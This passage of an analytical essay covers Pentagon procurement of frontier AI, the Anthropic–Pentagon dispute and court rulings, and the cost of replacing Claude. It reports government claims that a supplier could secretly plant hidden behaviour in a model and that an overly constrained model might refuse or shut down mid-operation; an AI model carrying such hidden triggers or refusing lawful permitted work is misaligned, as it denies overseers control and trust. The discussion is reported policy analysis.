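Hegseth's memorandum also requires the Pentagon to arrange with suppliers to have their newest models in military use within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion in future purchases. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, 19 May 2026. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse of Google Public Sector, the executive who gave the agent count, recalls that a year earlier many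 suppliers had planned to charge the government for new versions, if they provided them at all.

The government gets a current model this way, but the supplier still decides when to release a new one and what to change. Thirty days also leaves little time for testing. The Department of War memorandum lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to speed, along with security authorisations and contracting. It also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some of those requirements are surely pointless paperwork, but others let officials find out if the new version is worse than the old one at a particular military task.

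Savings measured against a list price don't account for the risk that a contract with a low first price can become expensive at renewal. GSA negotiates prices for the whole government through its OneGov programme. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reported in August that GSA had agreed to extend some of these deals and was negotiating new ones. By the time a deal comes up for renewal, staff have built their own tools on the product, so the vendor can demand a higher price because switching would be difficult.

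### Exit and the rules against lock-in

The main federal rules against vendor lock-in are in an OMB memorandum of April 2025 known as M-25-22. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to consider, before they buy, whether they will be able to move their data and connect other products. It asks them to look for signs of lock-in when suppliers demonstrate a system. It also tells them to revise their procedures so that contracts:

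- scope licences and other intellectual property rights to avoid lock-in
- keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as the agency needs them
- permanently forbid the supplier to train commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent

The second item comes closest to addressing sudden withdrawal, but the memorandum leaves each agency to write its own terms, and a small agency may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large supplier. The rules apply to new contracts and renewals from about the end of September 2025. As far as public records show, they remain in force, and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a database entry from July, still lists them. A later OMB memorandum on political bias in AI adds documentation requirements for suppliers, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance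 Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

M-25-22 exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for commanding forces and controlling weapons. The Pentagon accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts, and its most sensitive purchases are outside the rules.

Hegseth's memorandum partly fills the gap by requiring managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs. The interfaces and documentation must be good enough for another company to connect a new component without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this, the Pentagon could replace a language model inside a larger platform fairly easily, though replacing the platform itself would be much harder.

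The government can end an ordinary federal contract whenever it likes, through a power called termination for convenience. If the contract is well drafted, the government takes its data with it. The supplier keeps the model, and an integrator such as Palantir keeps the platform. Suppliers can also have termination rights, but these may be weaker in practice than on paper. Tillipman cites a report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

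### Contracts as a substitute for policy

Tillipman objects more broadly that the United States now makes much of its military AI policy through these deals, which she calls regulation by contract. Unlike a statute, which binds everyone and comes out of a public process, a contract binds only the parties, who can negotiate it in private and amend it when it suits them. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days because of a user boycott and an open letter from employees. Even someone who likes the new wording should be uneasy about how it came about, since the terms might be weakened next time if the public objects less.

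Government contracts also affect companies and users outside them. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer, so its requirements can become de facto rules for the industry. Congress has imposed some reporting duties but hasn't decided which military uses of AI to allow. An article in Lawfare argues that one company's refusal can't constrain the government for long when another company will supply the same thing. Only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president.

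This criticism applies to Anthropic's approach as well as the Pentagon's. A company that writes its own ban on mass surveillance into a contract is also settling a public question in private, even if the ban is a good one. Its defenders can fairly reply that Congress had not set a rule, but that doesn't make a contract a durable way to establish one.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that procurement can influence how companies design a system, whereas the legal review of a new weapon assesses whether a state may use it. A buyer is well placed to influence design by requiring documentation, testing and modular interfaces. Unlike OpenAI's surveillance terms, these requirements can be published once and applied to every supplier. Although procurement is a poor way to decide whom the state may watch or kill, it seems a reasonable way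 to get a product that officials can inspect and replace.

### The case for buying

Nobody has shown that a government could have matched the commercial developers' pace alone. GenAI.mil went from an order to a working service in 54 days, and Marcuse argues in a CNAS essay that the Pentagon now leads most large companies in how fast and how widely it adopts AI. But Marcuse works for a company that profits from the platform, and the evidence is about adoption rather than results. The Pentagon says that many tasks now take days instead of months, but it hasn't published measurements. The dates are still strong evidence of speed, at least for Gemini. The long wait for ChatGPT suggests that speed depends on the supplier and the arrangement, and that buying doesn't guarantee it.

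Competition between suppliers helps in everyday use, as well as letting governments threaten to switch. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that people who can put the same question to several models learn where each one fails. A choice of suppliers will not prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and Kahn also wants training against it.

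The best argument for buying frontier AI rather than building it may be that customers share the development cost. In his memorandum, Hegseth writes of drawing on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment, which commercial customers help to repay. A state that built a model only for itself would bear the whole cost. But a low cost to the supplier doesn't guarantee a low price to the government. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that proposed changes to defence purchasing law would reduce both the cost data that contractors must disclose and the testing of their claims. Without that information, the Pentagon must rely on competition to keep prices down, and competition is weakest at renewal.

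Parity with commercial users means that soldiers have models at work as good as the ones on their phones at home. Marcuse would extend this principle to hardware by moving the Pentagon from separate government data centres towards secured commercial ones. The military would then not have to compete with the rest of the economy for scarce chips and power, and Marcuse expects a dispersed commercial network to be harder to attack. The move would also make the military more dependent on a few cloud companies, including Google.

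The government could keep these advantages without using contracts to set the limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could write those limits into law, and the Pentagon could still get each new Gemini model on the day of its release. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a narrower bill, proposed by two senators in October 2026, that would require large AI contractors to report security risks and incidents to the Pentagon.

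## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress had not decided which military uses of AI to allow, so Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over two of them in a contract negotiation. The talks began politely in the autumn of 2025, but by March 2026 the Pentagon had taken the unprecedented step of declaring Anthropic, one of its suppliers, a danger to national security. By the end of September, one federal court had ruled the declaration unlawful and another had upheld a parallel one.

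### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August order, and the two sides dispute little of it. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The companies that put Claude on military systems agreed to a usage policy that was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting software choose and attack targets without a human decision. For two years the Pentagon didn't treat either ban as a security risk.

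In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", much the same wording that Hegseth's January memorandum soon required in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, it said, Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. Its objection to surveillance was that lawmakers hadn't written the law with AI in mind. Officials may already hold or buy scattered records about a person, and AI makes it easy to assemble those records into a profile, and to do the same for millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the official using it intended.

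### From emails to an ultimatum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

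One exchange did lasting damage. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would sound to a commander like having to ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

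Michael also objected to an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular operation. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Meanwhile the argument had become public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

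On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

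It is hard to see how the same company could be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without, and Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that the security fears weren't genuine. The government can partly answer that a product can be both valuable and risky, and that either measure would have ended the supplier's say over how the military used it. That answer works if the Pentagon feared a refusal, but if it feared sabotage, it makes little sense to compel the suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for a war.

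Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which supplies chips to Anthropic and shares the Pentagon's cloud contract, to give up one of the two customers.

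Civilian agencies began dropping Claude the same day. Within a week the Treasury had removed it, and the agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile had issued stop-work orders.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

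More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company forecast that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

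### What Anthropic could and could not control

Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Neither is possible with Claude Gov, a static copy that Anthropic can't reach. It includes a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Michael repeated the warning about a mid-operation shutdown in a court declaration on 17 March, but left it out of a new declaration a week later. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

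Anthropic's two bans were therefore only promises by its customers, and it wouldn't learn of a breach unless somebody disclosed it. It could then complain, sue or try to end the licence. The bans gave Anthropic only a weak veto, but they probably still had some effect, since military lawyers and large contractors don't lightly break licence terms.

A supplier has more influence over a model before delivery than after. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and if training leaves a model inclined to refuse certain requests, it will refuse them on a sealed network too. This became the government's main argument. Its lawyers said Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to suit its own moral and policy views. Parloff's (2026) diary of the July hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, records their concern about undisclosed guardrails that reflect a company's private morality.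 According to Fortune (2026), the lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them.

Lin answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before use, with prompts that imitate the intended tasks. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. Lin's reply is a good answer to the case the government presented, but the technical problem remains, because tests can't prove that no untried prompt would set off a hidden behaviour. The Pentagon is right to worry about this, though it conceded that the same worry applies to every large AI model. The worry therefore can't explain why it excluded only Anthropic, and the government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company.

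Anthropic could also withhold new versions or refuse to renew its contract, leaving the Pentagon with an ageing model. This is probably a supplier's strongest source of influence, but Anthropic did not threaten to use it, and Amodei's offers to help with a changeover suggest it did not intend to.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Legal challenges under each go to a different court, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains.

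| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Government information technology more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Required, but the agency may delay it if national security is urgent |
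| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion upheld by two to one, 25 September |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the direct route to the appeals court. Because of that route, three judges in Washington considered the § 4713 exclusion without a trial court's findings on it, while Lin, in San Francisco, considered the § 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February.

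### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Lin held that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit § 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the law because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Unlike a saboteur, who works in secret, Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and defended them in the newspapers.

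In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under § 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A model could shut down this way because of its training, even if Anthropic had no access to it after delivery and no ill will. On this view of the risk, the government's concession about remote access, which badly damaged its case in California, matters much less.

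Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were already split at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas focused on how unpredictable the model is and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

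The wording of § 4713 gives the majority some support. "Any person" means the risk need not come from an enemy, and the definition covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product or how it works. A supplier that trains a model to follow the supplier's own policy arguably does that. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

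If an opaque product and distrust of its maker are enough to justify excluding a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company it has fallen out with. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors in general. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in both cases.

### Punishment for speech, or refusal of a contract

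The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for criticising it. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive for all the measures against the company. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The same judges had already given that reason in an April order (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

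Some evidence supports each reading. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it went to the press. In the majority's favor, Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract clause two days before Amodei publicly refused, and Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without reprisal. But the two bans had also been in place for years without reprisal. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the clause wouldn't have removed the supposed danger. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

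The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott together with the designation, and measures that broad look like punishment. The government also conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks more like a buyer's decision. But this doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Lin also found the § 3252 designation unlawful in its own right, and both designations relied largely on Michael's memo.

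### Notice, evidence and deference

Lin ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to reply, because the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. She relied on an August D.C. Circuit decision that faulted the Pentagon for labelling the firm Hesai a "Chinese military company" without proper notice.

*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) describes how the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during an active military conflict. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for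 up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use Claude. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

Lin also found faults in how the Pentagon had applied § 3252. Hegseth had to explain why no less intrusive measure would work, but he only asserted that none would. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. Later events made the Pentagon's stated fear harder to believe. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. Lin did side with the government against a few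 of Anthropic's claims, including the claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

The two courts differ most in how much they trust an official's prediction. Lin accepted that judges owe deference on national security but wanted a concrete reason to suspect this company. The majority in Washington held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. The government may have to wait until the harm is done if judges demand evidence of planned sabotage, but the limits Congress wrote into the statute don't restrain the Secretary much if distrust is sufficient.

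### After the rulings

In practice, both rulings can stand for now. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, even where a contractor would install it. Lin's decision stops the government-wide ban and the boycott, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same panel or all of its judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those urging the full court to rehear the case. Morse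 thinks it probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing.

### Who may set limits on lawful use

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, and Lin repeatedly said the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes. According to WFMD, the Pentagon has said it doesn't want to use AI for either disputed purpose. The two sides disagree about whether a supplier may insist on a limit that the law doesn't impose, and about what the government may do to a supplier that does.

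Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In his view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is partly about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or change the law, but the public doesn't elect a company's board. The argument is also practical, since a company seldom knows the classified facts behind an operation. If each supplier set its own forbidden uses, one system might permit an order that another blocked. Other companies could also use the same right in ways that supporters of Anthropic's limits might oppose. For example, an owner might refuse to let the military use a model to defend an ally the owner disliked.

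Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to supply a model for a particular use is different from commanding troops, because the military remains free to do the same thing by other means. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their equipment can't safely do, and a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails. Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weak safeguard where the law is out of date, particularly if the officials who want to use the system interpret the law first. Elections help less with secret surveillance, because voters can't judge a programme they've never heard of. The company's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic moral theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Their support doesn't settle the question, but it makes the objection hard to dismiss as one company's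 ideology.

A supplier's refusal comes close to a veto if the government has only one good model ready to use, but if it has several, it merely loses one supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, yet for a time Anthropic had been the only one of the four developers with models in classified work. Thayer's point about embedded suppliers is strong in that situation. But easy replacement also weakens Anthropic's position. OpenAI signed a deal within days of the ultimatum, so Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent the uses it opposed.

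The two bans also deserve separate treatment. The ban on autonomous weapons rests on the claim that the models are not reliable enough for that use. A developer has relevant knowledge of this, the Pentagon could test the claim, and the reason for the ban would disappear if the models became reliable enough. On surveillance, Anthropic has no special authority to say how much the state may learn about its citizens. But until Congress acts, removing Anthropic's limit leaves that decision to the executive branch, which would also carry out the surveillance.

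Neither argument justifies everything the government did. If commanders should decide on lawful uses, the Pentagon had good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. But that principle doesn't justify making the Treasury stop using Claude, or making contractors drop it for work unrelated to the military. The § 4713 exclusion is the hardest part to judge, because Claude could return to the Pentagon's systems inside another company's product even after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules couldn't deal with this. She thought they probably could, and that the Pentagon had never explained why not.

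## What dependence on a supplier does to military readiness

Military readiness is a force's ability to carry out its missions when ordered. Missing spare parts and untrained crews reduce it. Readiness also came to depend on AI models once American forces used them to sort intelligence and suggest targets. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it had to replace, during a war with Iran, the only frontier model on its classified networks.

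### What AI readiness consists of

FPRI (2026), a foreign policy think tank, reads the Pentagon's January AI strategy as a bet on diffusion, the speed at which a promising capability moves from experiment to trusted use in the field. That speed matters, but a force that adopts a model quickly can still be helpless if it loses access to it. The table breaks AI's part in readiness into five components and pairs each with a figure that people could easily mistake for a measure of that component.

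| Component | What to measure | What to avoid counting instead |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of hours in which users get usable answers for a given task | User accounts |
| Replacement time | Days from losing a model to having an approved substitute that does the task equally well | Minutes needed to install a new model |
| Spare computing capacity | How many times normal demand the approved machines can handle in a crisis | Total size of the supplier's data centres |
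| Operation without a connection | Days a unit can work while cut off, and which tasks it can still do | Copies of the model at headquarters |
| Skilled staff | Government employees who can test and run a model without the supplier's help | People who have taken a course in using it |

Spare computing capacity for classified work is hard to find at short notice, because officials can only send secret data to machines that already have security approval, not to any commercial data centre with idle chips. The components of readiness can also conflict, because each new user who builds tools and habits around a model makes it more useful but slower to replace.

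### The removal of Claude

In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), published just before the ban, people familiar with the dispute estimated that the military would need at least three months to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks. They thought replacing the capability could take a year or more. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's models, so it had no inventory to plan from.

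Hegseth's six-month phase-out would have ended on 27 August, but a 180-day order in March moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a nearly identical order that moved it to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the main difference was that the April order no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. This may be because a judge had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier.

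Davies allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. Officials were to start with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That order makes sense if the supplier is the danger, but if a hastily tested replacement is the greater danger, it first exposes the systems that can least tolerate errors.

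Many of the staff moving off Claude disliked the change. In Reuters interviews that Air Force Times (2026) published in March, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. An official said colleagues had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement. These accounts are anonymous and come mostly from people who liked the product, and anyone glad to be rid of Claude had less reason to talk to a reporter. Still, the account of the return to Excel is specific and easy to believe.

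Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude was helping forces identify potential targets in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon therefore avoided a gap in the spring partly by continuing to rely on the company it had declared a danger.

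The order reached contractors slowly. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes a similar Air Force letter to many of the biggest military contractors in mid-July. Within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by", meaning they didn't have to remove anything for the moment, and warned that the instructions might change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official said that the pause was temporary and that the department-wide ban was absolute.

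By then, contractors that had complied promptly had spent money on a requirement that no longer applied, while those that had waited had lost nothing. Contractors may therefore be slower to comply the next time the Pentagon sets a deadline. Even finding out what to remove was expensive. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes companies receiving several different certification forms in the same week, some of which covered every subcontractor's software and carried a warning that a false answer could be a crime. The firm advises contractors to record the extra labour and delay because they may be able to claim compensation, so the Pentagon may end up paying part of the cost.

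The National Security Agency (NSA) never fully broke with Anthropic. Officials told the Times in August that it could use the company's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis, to test the military's network defences and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting it off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) connects this use to a waiver in NSPM-11, a June presidential memorandum that otherwise orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. The Pentagon had signed agreements with eight other companies in May, but officials evidently didn't think any of them offered a substitute for this task.

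It is harder to say how far the replacement had gone by December 2026. In August officials told the Times that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that once used the classified version of Claude had switched. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael gave a lower figure on 10 September, "about 90%", and expected to finish by the end of the month. He also said all the work on the Maven Smart System had moved months before. The two figures may measure different things, and neither came with a definition. The appeals court ruling that Reuters reported on 25 September gave the Pentagon no legal reason to stop. Most of the classified work had clearly moved by the autumn, but Michael's forecast doesn't prove that the last tenth moved on time, and his figure leaves out contractors' own software.

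Even 90 per cent in just over six months is faster than some insiders expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Officials may have certified the replacements faster than usual or asked for less proof, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

### Why a new model takes more than a new access key

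An application usually reaches a model through an access key, a code that works like a password. Changing the key and the address takes minutes. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said it is simple to replace one model with another, which is probably true of the model itself.

An analyst's tool that reads field reports and drafts a daily summary might rely on prompts, the standing instructions to the model, that its developers wrote by trial and error with Claude. A different model may respond to the same prompts by dropping a source or ignoring a length limit. If the tool also lets the model search a database, the new model has to phrase its searches in the exact form the database accepts. The team has to repeat its tests, because Claude's error rate doesn't predict the new model's. Security officials then have to approve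 the tool with its new model for use on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months".

Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and one person familiar with the system told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some of this dependence is less serious, because a program that Claude wrote will keep running without Claude, whereas a workflow that sends each document to Claude will stop. But the purge didn't clearly distinguish between the two. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said contractors might struggle even to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Removing such code costs money without making the military any less dependent on the company's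 service.

Replacing Claude with Gemini, or the reverse, may also mean preparing and approving a different computing environment. A defence official told Defense One that Claude reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. Google trains Gemini on its own chips and runs it in its own cloud.

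Users' habits are the hardest thing to transfer to a new model. People who have worked with a model for months know which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones, and that the danger is greatest for the heaviest users. An availability figure would not show this problem, because the new system would be running normally.

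Even so, Claude was probably relatively easy to replace. Kahn described the military's version in March as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Replacing a model that carries out long tasks across many systems will mean rebuilding more connections and testing more behaviour.

### Remedies and their costs

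Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 also promises rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. This approach has some support in industry. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it doesn't rely on a single language model for any part of its work, though it has an incentive to reassure its largest customer.

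A second supplier is expensive mainly because the work is ongoing. Each model needs its own prompts, tests, security approval and trained users, and much of this work must be repeated for each new version. An agency can save money by signing a contract with a second supplier and doing none of this work, but it would then have to start the work after the first supplier has gone. The cheapest second model to add usually runs in the same cloud as the first, so an outage of that cloud would stop both.

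Common interfaces reduce the programming needed to switch models. Developers write applications for one shared layer of software, which translates requests for whichever model is in use. Someone has to maintain that layer, and applications may lose features that only one model offers. If the layer fails, every application that relies on it fails too. Even with a shared layer, test results and users' habits from one model don't transfer to another.

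A stored fallback is an older licensed or open-weight model kept on government machines, ready to start. It is the one remedy here that also works when a unit loses its connection, provided the unit has a copy and the hardware to run it. The government must pay for regular drills and for machines that may sit idle. If the model is licensed, the contract must also let the government keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. A year-old model may be adequate for summarising reports but of little use for finding flaws in an adversary's network, which is what the NSA wanted from Mythos.

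Hegseth's January memorandum requires modular designs, and most of their cost comes at the start. The contractor has to document its interfaces and give up some of its hold over the customer, and it will presumably charge for both. The Pentagon also has to test components in combination, because those that work separately can still fail together. Jessica Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the new presidential policy on suppliers will mean little until agencies write it into individual contracts.

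### An illustrative calculation

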